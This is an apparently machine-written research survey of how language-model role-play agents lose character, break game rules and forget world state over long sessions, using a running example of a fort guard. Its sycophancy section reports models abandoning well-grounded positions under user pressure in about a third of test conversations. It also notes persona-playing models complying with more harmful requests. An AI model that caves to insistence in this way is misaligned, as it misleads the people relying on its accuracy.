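# Long-horizon persona and rule consistency in interactive roleplay agents

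## What a role-playing model has to keep consistent

A role-playing agent is a program that uses a language model to speak and act as a particular character. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, lists interactive fiction, video game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants among their uses. A language model can also run a whole game. In a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons (D&D), each player speaks for one character, while the game master (also called the narrator, Dungeon Master or Keeper) narrates the world, plays all the other characters and applies the rules. Players say in ordinary language what their characters try to do, and dice decide uncertain outcomes. A campaign can last many sessions, and everyone expects events from the first session to still count in the tenth.

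A language model by itself keeps no record of the game between replies. On each turn (one player message and the model's reply), ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model will continue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness that builds its context, calls its tools and tracks state.

The system prompt comes first in the assembled text. Whoever deploys the model writes it in advance, and the model is trained to give it priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and a player counts as a user. The system prompt usually contains the persona, which is the character with its history, traits and way of speaking. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* advises developers to describe the character's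 personality, background and quirks there in detail, and to reinforce the role in long conversations by starting the model's replies with the character's name tag. A model with no assigned persona acts as its default assistant, the helpful AI character it learned in training. Drift is the gradual movement away from a persona or an instruction as a conversation gets longer, often back towards that assistant.

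A game master's prompt is similar. In *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara (2025) told a Llama 3.1 model to "track the state of the world and keep it consistent". The instruction doesn't supply a record of past events, so their setup used a software library called Concordia to store them and fetch the relevant ones.

The prompt and history must together fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness commonly uses compaction, in which the model summarises the history and a new window starts from the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends compaction and having the agent keep notes outside the window, and warns that recall becomes less accurate as the window fills.

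### A locked door and a wounded guard

Suppose a model runs a game set in a border fort. Its system prompt describes Odo, a guard who talks in short, sour sentences, is loyal to his captain and takes no bribes. The prompt also includes the rule that a player must roll 15 or more on a twenty-sided die to force a lock, with one try per lock. On turn 12 a crossbow bolt hits Odo in the left knee. On turn 20 the player tries to force the armoury door, rolls a 6, and the door stays locked.

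At turn 140, the model could fail in three ways. If Odo has become chatty and offers a bulleted list of options, the model has lost his character. If the armoury door gives way on a second try with a roll of 9, the model has broken the rules. If Odo sprints up the tower stairs, the model has lost the world state, which is whatever is currently true in the fiction, including places, possessions, injuries and what each character knows.

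Any of this can change, as long as the change has a cause in the story. A knee can heal, somebody may find the armoury key, and Odo may even come to like the player. *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-playing with several agents, has a good test of character consistency, which is whether the text would still be recognisably the same person with the names removed. Its criteria include speaking style, knowledge and skills that fit the character's background, and motives and values that don't shift abruptly or without reason.

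### Why the guard runs

When Odo sprints on turn 140, the player sees the same sentence whatever went wrong, but the repair depends on the cause.

The wound may no longer be in the model's context, because turn 12 fell out of the window or a summary left it out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, observed this kind of loss in a coding task where agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, though models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differed a lot in how much they dropped. Coding accuracy stayed roughly flat however early the harness compacted the context, because the agents could reread their own files. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026)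 gives an everyday example in which a summary keeps the task of deleting promotional and spam emails but loses the condition the user attached to it.

A coding project keeps many of its facts in files that the model can reread, but a game detail such as the bolt in Odo's knee is in no file unless somebody created one. Memory systems are meant to fill this gap by storing facts outside the context window and bringing them back.

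The model may also have Odo's wound in its context window and still write him climbing the stairs. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which a value changes several times and the model answers with an old one. They gave models operational logs of 2,048 steps and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, and ran into its output limit on nine others. Given a plain snapshot of the current state, both answered all 40 correctly. Working out the current state from a long history of dependent steps is much harder than recalling one wound, so these scores probably overstate the risk of the error with Odo. But Guo and colleagues also examined the internal activations of smaller models on simpler dialogues. When Qwen2.5-7B replied with an outdated preference, a simple classifier reading its activations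 still gave the current preference an average probability of 85%, so the model had registered the update but still answered from the older text.

Agents that fail at other kinds of work show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. According to *ArcANE*, agents playing characters are widely reported to slide into generic replies even though the context is intact.

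The remaining possibility is that the player talked the model out of it. The player insists that the bolt missed him, and the model agrees. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency outside fiction in eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user put pressure on each model over ten messages, five from each side. Under one of the scoring rules, a model should not abandon a position it had good grounds for because of insistence, distress or status alone. The models broke that rule in 33% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy, with a range from 14% to 46%. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single exchange would have missed them. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut the 33% to 5% but made the answers colder.

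Fiction makes it harder to tell when a model has given in to a player. A good game master accepts many details that players invent, such as a scar, a brother in the next town, or a fear of deep water. The model has to distinguish these from claims about things the player doesn't control, like whether a bolt hit a guard. NCP-Bench, a benchmark for interactive stories, tests how well a plot holds up when players push against it.

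Which fix helps depends on the cause. A stored note about the knee helps when the summary left that detail out, but it does little if the model has the note in its context and doesn't use it, or discards it when asked.

### Asking, judging and checking by code

The most direct way to measure consistency is to pause the roleplay and ask the model a question with a known answer, such as "Which knee did the bolt hit?", which makes scoring easy. *PICon* (2026) interrogates agents that play realistic people and judges their consistency only from their answers, so it also works on commercial services with secret prompts. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) includes questions about events a persona has lived through and expertise it should have. However, a correct answer about the knee doesn't show that the model would account for the injury when writing a chase scene, and the question itself reminds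 the model of the injury.

Multiple-choice questions can also give a fair idea of how often a model fails but a poor idea of why. When Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing preferences, its accuracy was nearly the same whether it answered freely or chose from options. But 82% of its wrong free answers repeated an old preference, compared with only 29% of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

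A second method gives the transcript to an LLM judge, another language model that looks for contradictions, without interfering with the game. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the judge as a function J(x, y), where y is the line being checked and x is the persona prompt or an earlier line. J is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. The argument for using a language model is that older classifiers may miss contradictions that take some understanding to notice. For example, "He took the stairs two at a time" contradicts "the bolt shattered his knee", though the two lines have no key words in common.

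It is unclear how far these judges can be trusted. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play answers correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 between the annotators themselves. In *Persistent Personas?*, the judge matched a human rater's score exactly 64% of the time and came within one point on a five-point scale 94% of the time. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) reports that three judges agreed only moderately on role-play (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although their average tracked human ratings well. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested a more basic skill, identifying which character is speaking, and concluded that the judges of the time did not yet match humans.

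Judges can also pass agents on the wrong criterion. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes a judge that rated agents as consistent because their final move was legal, even though their reasoning had completely ignored their persona. Most of these checks also compare ratings of single answers or of general quality. Finding the one line on turn 140 that contradicts a line on turn 12 is instead a search problem, and a judge with a long transcript in its context window can miss the wound just as the game master did.

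Code avoids that. If the harness stores the armoury door as locked and the roll as a 9, a few lines of code can reject the move that opens it. Guo and colleagues checked their logs similarly, by replaying every operation in a program and comparing the result with the model's answer. Such a check covers only what somebody encoded. It can't check whether Odo still sounds like Odo, and it misses a door that opens in the prose but stays locked in the stored state, unless something else translates the prose into state. That translator can also make mistakes.

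### What one percent per turn does

Small error rates compound over a long roleplay. If each turn independently has the same chance *h* of a consistency error, the chance of getting through *n* turns without one is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If *h*, the chance of a break on each turn, is 1% (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 37% of sessions reach turn 100 without a break and about 5% reach turn 300. Half have had a break by turn 69. For 95% of sessions to reach turn 300 without one, the model would have to break no more than roughly once in 5,800 turns.

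In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to agents at work. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He offered a constant failure rate as a baseline for measuring deviations, which do occur.

Some evidence points to steeper decay than the formula predicts. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 22% of tasks about four times as long as the short ones, compared with the 33% expected if errors were independent. Part of this decay comes from earlier errors causing later ones, which doesn't affect the formula because it follows a session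 only up to its first break. An Odo who has sprinted once will probably sprint again, but the session had already failed at the first sprint. The formula is too optimistic if a first break becomes more likely as the game goes on, which seems plausible as the context window fills, summaries accumulate and the player keeps pushing.

However, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success curves alone can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. Suppose half of all sessions are quiet, with a 0.2% chance of a break per turn, and half are difficult, with a 1.8% chance. The average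 risk starts at 1%, yet about 28% of sessions survive 300 turns, compared with 5% if every session had a 1% risk. The risk seems to fall over time only because nearly all the difficult sessions have dropped out. Zhao proposes running the same task several times, which in a game would mean using the same fort, the same Odo and the same sort of player.

### Dungeons & Dragons as a challenge

Researchers took an interest in role-playing games well before models could sustain them. After computers won at chess and Go, several researchers proposed Dungeons & Dragons (D&D) as a next challenge because it is played in language and the state of its world is spread across the game master and several players. Chess and Go, by contrast, have a fixed board that both players can see.

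Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, turned the proposal into a dataset of 896 campaigns from a web forum where people play by posting. It holds about 815,000 turns, each a single post, and 58 million words. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Google's LaMDA, a conversational model with 64 billion parameters, on this dataset. One version wrote the next post, and another tracked the game state: each character's name, class, fantasy race, pronouns and current action, and whether a fight was going on.

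The tracker's accuracy on individual items ranged from 76% to 89%. Its joint accuracy, the share of cases where it got all six items right, was 58%. If its mistakes had been independent, joint accuracy would have been about 29%, so the mistakes must have clustered in the same posts. The tracker scored 82% on whether a fight was going on, lower than the 89% scored by a baseline that always gave the more common answer. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that tracking the full state might require more than a fine-tuned model.

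The 58% figure dates from 2022 and is weak evidence about present models. The version that wrote posts could see only the previous seven, while some of the models that Salle and colleagues tested have context windows of a million tokens (word fragments). Human raters read the output but never played against the model. The team labeled the game state using pattern-matching rules that it called imperfect. Those rules could not extract hit points, the number that records how much injury a character can still take, so the study could not check whether the model kept track of a guard's wounds.

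## The Persistent Personas study of characters over 100 rounds

The 2022 LaMDA experiment could not show whether a character lasts through a long game. Chat models with system prompts made that testable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure drift, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to "Always reply in French" and the other to respond with lots of joy.

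After each conversation, the researchers went back to every round, replaced the message to the French-speaking copy with a fixed probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had it reply again. A few lines of code estimated the probability that the new reply was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts like the French one, some about languages or answer formats and others about facts to remember or characters to play. Each prompt had its own scoring program, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge.

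In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the models followed their prompts significantly less well within the eight rounds. They also began to follow each other's prompts. In the example above, the French speaker would gradually become more joyful.

If a model takes on its partner's manner, we can't tell from a conversation between two models how much of the drift comes from length alone. The kind of conversation also affects drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding that instructions to debate made the personas of interacting models less stable.

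### One conversation, cut at ten points

*Persistent Personas?*, by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, uses a fixed list of 102 messages, rather than a second model, for the user's side of every conversation. The paper appeared in December 2025 and at the EACL conference in March 2026.

The researchers call their method dialogue conditioning. A model receives a character in its system prompt and answers 102 messages, with its earlier replies in view. The researchers save the transcript and cut it at ten evenly spaced points, which gives openings of 0, 11, 22 and so on up to 102 rounds. They ask the same test questions after each opening and compare the answers. Suppose Gaston, the conceited hunter from Beauty and the Beast, sounds like himself after 0 rounds and like a customer support agent after 102. The model, character prompt and question are the same, so the conversation must account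 for the difference. The answers never go back into the transcript, so a test question can't remind the model of its character in later rounds.

Dialogue conditioning takes much less computation than holding a new conversation for every question. The tests for Gaston contain 1,370 questions. If each had its own conversation, the model would have to write about 140,000 replies to reach round 102. With dialogue conditioning, it writes 102 replies once, then 1,370 answers at each cut. Even so, the experiments took about 700 hours of high-end GPU time. But all the answers at a given cut share one conversation, so a single odd reply can affect them all. Running every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order, only partly guards against that.

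The team used eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the clueless office manager Michael Scott. They also ran a baseline with no persona to show how the default assistant handles the same messages. Half the conversations were persona-directed and consisted of interview questions about childhood, work, fears and favourite books. The other half were goal-oriented and used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model had 36 conversations, covering the eight characters and the baseline in two kinds of conversation and two orders.

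The study tested seven models: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their longest transcripts ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, and all of them fit in the models' context windows. The character description was therefore still in context at round 102, so any failures did not come from a summary dropping a detail about the character.

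### What faded, and how soon

An LLM judge scored the replies in the conversations themselves from 1 to 5 for knowledge (whether a reply fits the character's background), style (whether it reflects the character's personality) and in-character consistency (whether it avoids things like mentioning that the speaker is a language model). All three scores declined in both types of conversation. In goal-oriented conversations they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in interviews they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. From round 14 on, the goal-oriented replies were significantly worse than the interview replies.

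For the test questions about a character's past and expertise, the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The models won less often at every later cut than at round 0, with no significant difference between the two kinds of conversation. So a hundred interview questions about Gaston's life helped the model keep his voice for longer, but its answers about his life still got worse.

To measure personality, the researchers asked 44 open questions based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the results with a reference profile for each character. As the conversations went on, the characters moved away from their reference profiles and closer to the profile of the model with no persona. They ended up closer to the no-persona profile after goal-oriented conversations than after interviews.

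Refusals also changed over the conversations. The safety test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Before any conversation, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than the baseline did, but also refused more harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests then rose at every later test point until they matched or exceeded the baseline. Refusals of harmless requests rose in the interviews and fell in the goal-oriented conversations. The rise in the interviews is hard to explain as a return to the baseline, because the baseline refused fewer harmless requests to begin with.

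The reliability of these results depends on the judge, a small open model called Atla Selene Mini. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand and agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.65 overall, with 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character and only 0.12 for general instructions. The refusal results are solid as far as scoring goes, but the others are less certain, given the lower agreement and a single human rater who also worked on the study.

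Larger models lost significantly less of their characters' voice, personality and knowledge, though significant losses remained in even the largest models. The researchers grouped the seven models into three sizes: the smaller member of each family, the larger member, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Since the top group contains only Gemini, the comparison can't separate the effect of its size from that of its other characteristics.

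### Fading into the assistant

*Persistent Personas?* is best known for its evidence that when a model fails to stay in character, it mostly reverts to the default assistant. A model playing Lestat could also fail by becoming incoherent, contradicting itself or turning him into some other vampire.

The personality scores support that interpretation, because answers that had simply become random should have moved away from the character's profile without getting closer to the baseline's. But blander answers would also bring many different profiles closer together, so the scores alone are not conclusive.

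The researchers compared the wording of replies with and without a persona using Spotlight, a tool that finds groups of words typical of one set of texts and not another. When Gemini played Gaston at round 0, his replies stood out for "Magnificent" and for the pair "Gaston" and "fights". The replies without a persona stood out for "As an AI" and for "process" alongside "information". Over the conversations, patterns typical of the characters became rarer and patterns typical of the assistant became more common. Between the first and last points compared, the number of distinguishing patterns Spotlight found fell by 41% (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

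Even after 102 rounds, the tool still found more than half as many patterns as before, so the characters were recognisably different from the assistant. The 41% figure doesn't mean that 41% of the character had gone.

A reader who sees the whole transcript may notice the fading even less, because a long record can make it clear who is speaking even as each new line sounds less like them. In *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated users, personas were easier to tell apart where transcripts were longer, probably because a longer text has room for more of a speaker's habits. The correlation was 0.79, though across only five agents.

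Goal-oriented conversations speed this up even when the researchers compare conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that task instructions pull the model away from the character, and that the growing transcript dilutes the persona description.

The messages themselves make this plausible. To answer a question about Gaston's childhood, a model has to draw on the character, so each interview question reinforces the persona. It can answer a request about shortbread without the character, and training has given it a lot of practice at doing so. That reply then becomes part of the text the model continues from. A few of the messages also address the model as an AI, including "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?" If the model says once that it is an AI, that statement stays in the transcript for every later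 round. These few questions may account for some of the gap between the two kinds of conversation.

Measurements of what happens inside models fit this account. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three open models generally stayed in their default persona during conversations about code and most often drifted from it during conversations about therapy and philosophy. These models started with no assigned character, but the same tendency to stay in the default persona would make an assigned character harder to maintain through a long session of practical requests.

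A roleplaying game mixes questions to a character with practical requests. When the player asks Odo about the captain, the model has to draw on Odo's persona to answer, but a request for the grappling rules, an inventory or a list of exits naturally gets an assistant's reply. If the result carries over to games, the model should lose the character faster in sessions with a lot of bookkeeping.

### Does staying in character cost accuracy?

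Luz de Araujo and colleagues also claim a trade-off between playing a character and following instructions. At the start of a conversation, the models followed general instructions less well with a persona than without one. This gap closed as the persona faded.

The general-instruction scores are weak evidence for that claim. The judge and the human rater barely agreed on them, which the researchers attribute to pairs of answers that were equally good or equally bad. The judge was also told to prefer the answer truer to the character when two were similarly accurate, so the scores measure both accuracy and faithfulness to the character.

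A second test, IFBench, avoids both problems. It sets requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. Here too, models playing a character were generally less accurate than the baseline. Their accuracy mostly stayed the same as the character faded, with few significant changes from round 0, whereas a trade-off between staying in character and accuracy should have made it rise. In the long goal-oriented conversations, the scores with and without a persona converged because the baseline got worse.

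So the study gives good evidence that a persona lowers accuracy somewhat at the start, but much weaker evidence that a model regains that accuracy by losing the persona. The loss is also smaller in larger models. Some of it may even come from playing the character well. The system prompt required all responses to reflect the character's experiences, beliefs and vocabulary, and one of the general instructions is to convert a decimal number to binary. A model playing Gaston arguably breaks character if it does this well.

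### The objection to borrowed histories

Any test that starts from a saved transcript may be flawed because the transcript influences what the model writes next. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They took five real roleplay conversations of more than 20 rounds and rewrote the character's side of each in a specific, vivid version and a generic, repetitive one, keeping the same facts and events in both. Four models then continued each version from 20 different points.

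On a five-point scale, the models scored 0.21 points higher than the replies in the original conversations after the vivid version and 0.13 points lower after the dull one. Both figures reflect the models' skill as well as the effect of the history, because every model was compared with the same set of replies. Comparing the two versions directly isolates the effect of the history better, and gives a difference of 0.33 points. The difference was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 0.10 for GPT-5.1, so a borrowed history can also distort comparisons between models.

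Zhu and colleagues tested whether the judge was rewarding good histories instead of good replies. They kept the replies the same and swapped the histories that the judge saw. A weak reply looked worse after a vivid history, so the history had changed what the models wrote.

The objection applies only partly to dialogue conditioning. In *Persistent Personas?* each model continued from its own earlier replies, not another model's. But the user's messages came from a list, so nobody reacted when Gaston stopped sounding like Gaston. A real player might complain or leave, and either would change the rest of the conversation.

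The experiment also suggests how a persona's fading could reinforce itself. If dull earlier replies make the next one duller, a model that has just written ten plain recipes would be worse at playing Gaston afterward. Zhu and colleagues did not test this loop directly, because they did not feed the new replies back into the conversation.

Their alternative, a benchmark called PALATE, lets both sides shape the conversation. Five volunteers each chatted with a roleplay model for about 1,000 messages and rated its replies. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B to imitate each volunteer, including when that person tended to quit. A judge choosing between a real message and an imitation picked the imitation 56% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. It picked the imitation only 18% of the time when the researchers gave a model instructions for imitating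 the volunteers instead of training it. The five simulated users then talked freely with 16 models playing ten characters.

Despite the supposed trade-off, the models in PALATE that kept a more stable persona also tended to cooperate better with what the user wanted. The published averages for the two have a correlation of about 0.93 across the 16 models, and GPT-5.4 came first on both. The same judge gave both scores, and stronger models tend to be better at everything, so a persona may still make any one model less accurate. But somebody choosing a model for a game can find one that both stays in character and cooperates.

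### Newer models

The seven models in *Persistent Personas?* are all from 2025 or earlier, and later studies of drift have used other methods. The closest study, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, with 14 messages from each side. After every four messages, four LLM judges that had not seen the persona filled in a clinical questionnaire covering 18 symptoms. The symptoms drifted over the conversation, and none of the five kinds of reminder eliminated the drift.

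This shows that models newer than the 2025 ones still drift, even in conversations far shorter than 102 rounds. It doesn't show how common drift is, because the researchers used only students with moderate or severe symptoms. They chose these students because earlier work had found negligible drift in mild cases and in models with no persona. We would expect that pattern if characters fade towards the assistant, since a persona already close to it has little room to change. The friend was also a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the difficulty with Li and colleagues' conversations applies here too.

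The default assistant persona can also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked it through long coding sessions in 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models began to drift almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted at all. Compaction did not reliably restore the original manner. *The Assistant Axis* found that coding conversations stayed stable. The difference may come from the setting, since *ContextEcho* studied agents at work in sessions that could run to hundreds of steps or more, and scored their behaviour instead of their internal activations.

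### When a character should change

*Persistent Personas?* measures fidelity by comparing the model with a fixed description, but several of these descriptions include a character arc. Lestat begins selfish and hedonistic and becomes more compassionate, while Michael Scott learns about responsibility. A model that played Lestat's whole arc over 102 rounds would lose points when scored against a single personality profile.

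Character growth is an unlikely explanation for the decline that the researchers measured. A request for a recipe gives a vampire no reason to become kinder, and eight characters with different stories are unlikely to all develop into the same helpful assistant. Growth is a more plausible explanation for changes in a real game. If Odo warmed to a player who had saved his captain's life, a judge with only the original prompt would count that as drift.

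Under a static standard, a reply is consistent if it matches the original description, while under a dynamic standard it must match the character as changed by events in the story. The dynamic standard suits games better but is much harder to score, because the judge needs a record of what has happened and must decide whether those events justify the change.

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes software that stores a character's lasting traits separately from its current state. The traits stay fixed while the character responds to a situation. Over longer periods, the software uses records of events to propose changes to the traits, and tests those changes before adopting them. A run through material from all 141 episodes of the television series *Young Sheldon* showed that the software's parts could work together, but did not show that players would prefer the result.

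PALATE's scores show why stability alone is a poor target. GPT-5.5 read each complete session and rated it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, averaged here over all sessions:

| Model | Persona stability | Relationship development | Plot progression | Structure and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.86 | 4.14 | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.71 | 4.29 | 3.76 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.41 | 3.99 | 3.81 | 3.65 |
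| Grok 4.3 | 4.38 | 2.58 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.29 | 3.87 | 3.58 | 3.27 |

Grok 4.3 kept its characters slightly more stable than Claude Opus 4.8, but its plots barely advanced and its stories kept repeating themselves. Other judges ranked the models' whole sessions somewhat differently from GPT-5.5 (correlations of 0.70 and 0.53), so the small gaps in the table mean little, but the gap of almost two points in plot progression is large enough to matter.

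Published fiction provides a standard for judging how characters change, which a persona description lacks, because an author has already written their development. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 books and scripts roughly 50 to 70% of the way through, had six models play the characters from that point, and compared the results with the original continuations.

On the usual measure, these characters hardly drifted. The researchers interviewed each one at five points in the story about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change was zero for all six models. The setup helped characters more than the one in *Persistent Personas?* did, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. Each character had a detailed card, a current goal that the software updated and a growing memory of the plot, and no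 user made unrelated requests, such as asking for recipes. Interviews are also an easy test. Leins and colleagues point out that models can stay stable when asked directly about their persona while their spontaneous behaviour drifts.

The stories were flatter and cooler than the originals. Only seven of the 240 ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which the characters kept their goals and waited. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues went back to 3,846 decisions and removed the persona from each, leaving the character's name, location and factual memories. They classified every action by how hard the character pushed, from giving way to crossing a line through force, theft or deception.

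In about three out of four decisions, the model without the persona chose a level that also fit the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the level in fewer than one in five decisions. In about one in six, the model held back by default where the persona called for pressing on. A model could therefore answer every question about Odo correctly at turn 140 and still have played him with the assistant's default behavior since turn 1, if it had him wait politely whenever a real guard would have drawn his sword.

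## The Assistant Axis and ways to hold a character

Characters fade even when their description is still in the context window. The oldest explanation is attention decay. To write each token, a language model weighs all the earlier tokens in many parallel components called attention heads, and in each head the weights add up to 1. The system prompt has a fixed length, so it makes up less of the text as the conversation grows. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* further tokens would get *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the weight. A 500-token description of Odo would get half the weight after 500 tokens of play and 1% after 49,500.

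Li and colleagues suggested this as the cause of the drift they had measured in 2024. They tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns, whereas the formula predicts a smooth decline. They also proved, for a simplified network, that text the model writes stays within the narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while a user's text can add new ones. If that holds for real models, the player's words dilute Odo's description more than Odo's own lines do. But Li and colleagues had only seen attention and obedience decline together, and they called the causal link a hypothesis.

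Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the link in small models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal states along it, so any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference remained when the passage became ten times longer. The difference faded at the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or differed by only one word. A more distinctive prompt therefore leaves a larger trace but doesn't slow the loss.

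Xiang then cancelled the dilution by boosting attention to the prompt as the text grew. With this boost, a model with 160 million parameters kept 56% of the trace in a late layer after a tenfold increase in length, up from 22% without it. Boosting attention to a different stretch of text by the same amount left 30%. This is good evidence that dilution causes forgetting in these models. Boosting attention to the prompt also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. At half strength, the boost raised perplexity by only 2.6% and preserved 33% of the trace. Perplexity might rise less in a roleplay, because Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, and attending to an irrelevant prompt makes prediction worse.

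The half-strength boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of samples entirely in French rose from 31% without the boost to 94% with it, though boosted models tended to echo the instruction. Split-softmax, an earlier remedy by Li and colleagues, raises the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a knowledge test, split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B at least as faithful to its prompt as repeating the prompt did, without using extra context, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

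Attention decay leaves much unexplained. Xiang found that attention weights, the quantity Li and colleagues tracked, are a poor guide to how much of a prompt survives, because trained models put a lot of weight on tokens that carry none of its content. Dilution depends only on length, so it can't explain why personas in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster in task conversations. Dilution by itself also doesn't explain why a model that is losing a vampire persona would start to act like a helpful assistant.

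Part of a prompt can also outlast its direct influence by carrying over into the generated text. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text around token 512 with 81 to 84% accuracy, but could no longer identify its details, phrasing or genre. The prompt had set the language of the first lines, and those lines kept later ones in the same language. Odo's short, sour sentences could persist in the same way as long as he keeps producing them.

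### Finding the assistant inside the network

When a model processes a token, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) investigates where a model's activations lie in this space when it behaves as its default assistant, and where they move when it plays someone else. The paper studies Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

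The researchers had each model play 275 roles, among them an oracle, a gamer and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" An LLM judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations from the fully in-role answers to get one point per role. They found the default assistant's point in the same way, using prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no prompt. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the roles to the default assistant. Projecting a new reply's activations onto it gives a number for how much the model is behaving like the default assistant.

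The researchers also found a similar axis without that subtraction, by looking for the direction in which the roles differed most from one another. Ghosts and bards were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other. Pushing the activations along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with a push away from the assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

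To study drift, the researchers invented five users for each of four subjects (coding, writing, therapy and philosophical talk about AI) and gave each user 20 topics. This made 100 conversations per subject, each with up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and the model being tested had no system prompt. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They moved much further away in the therapy and philosophy conversations. The pattern held for all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

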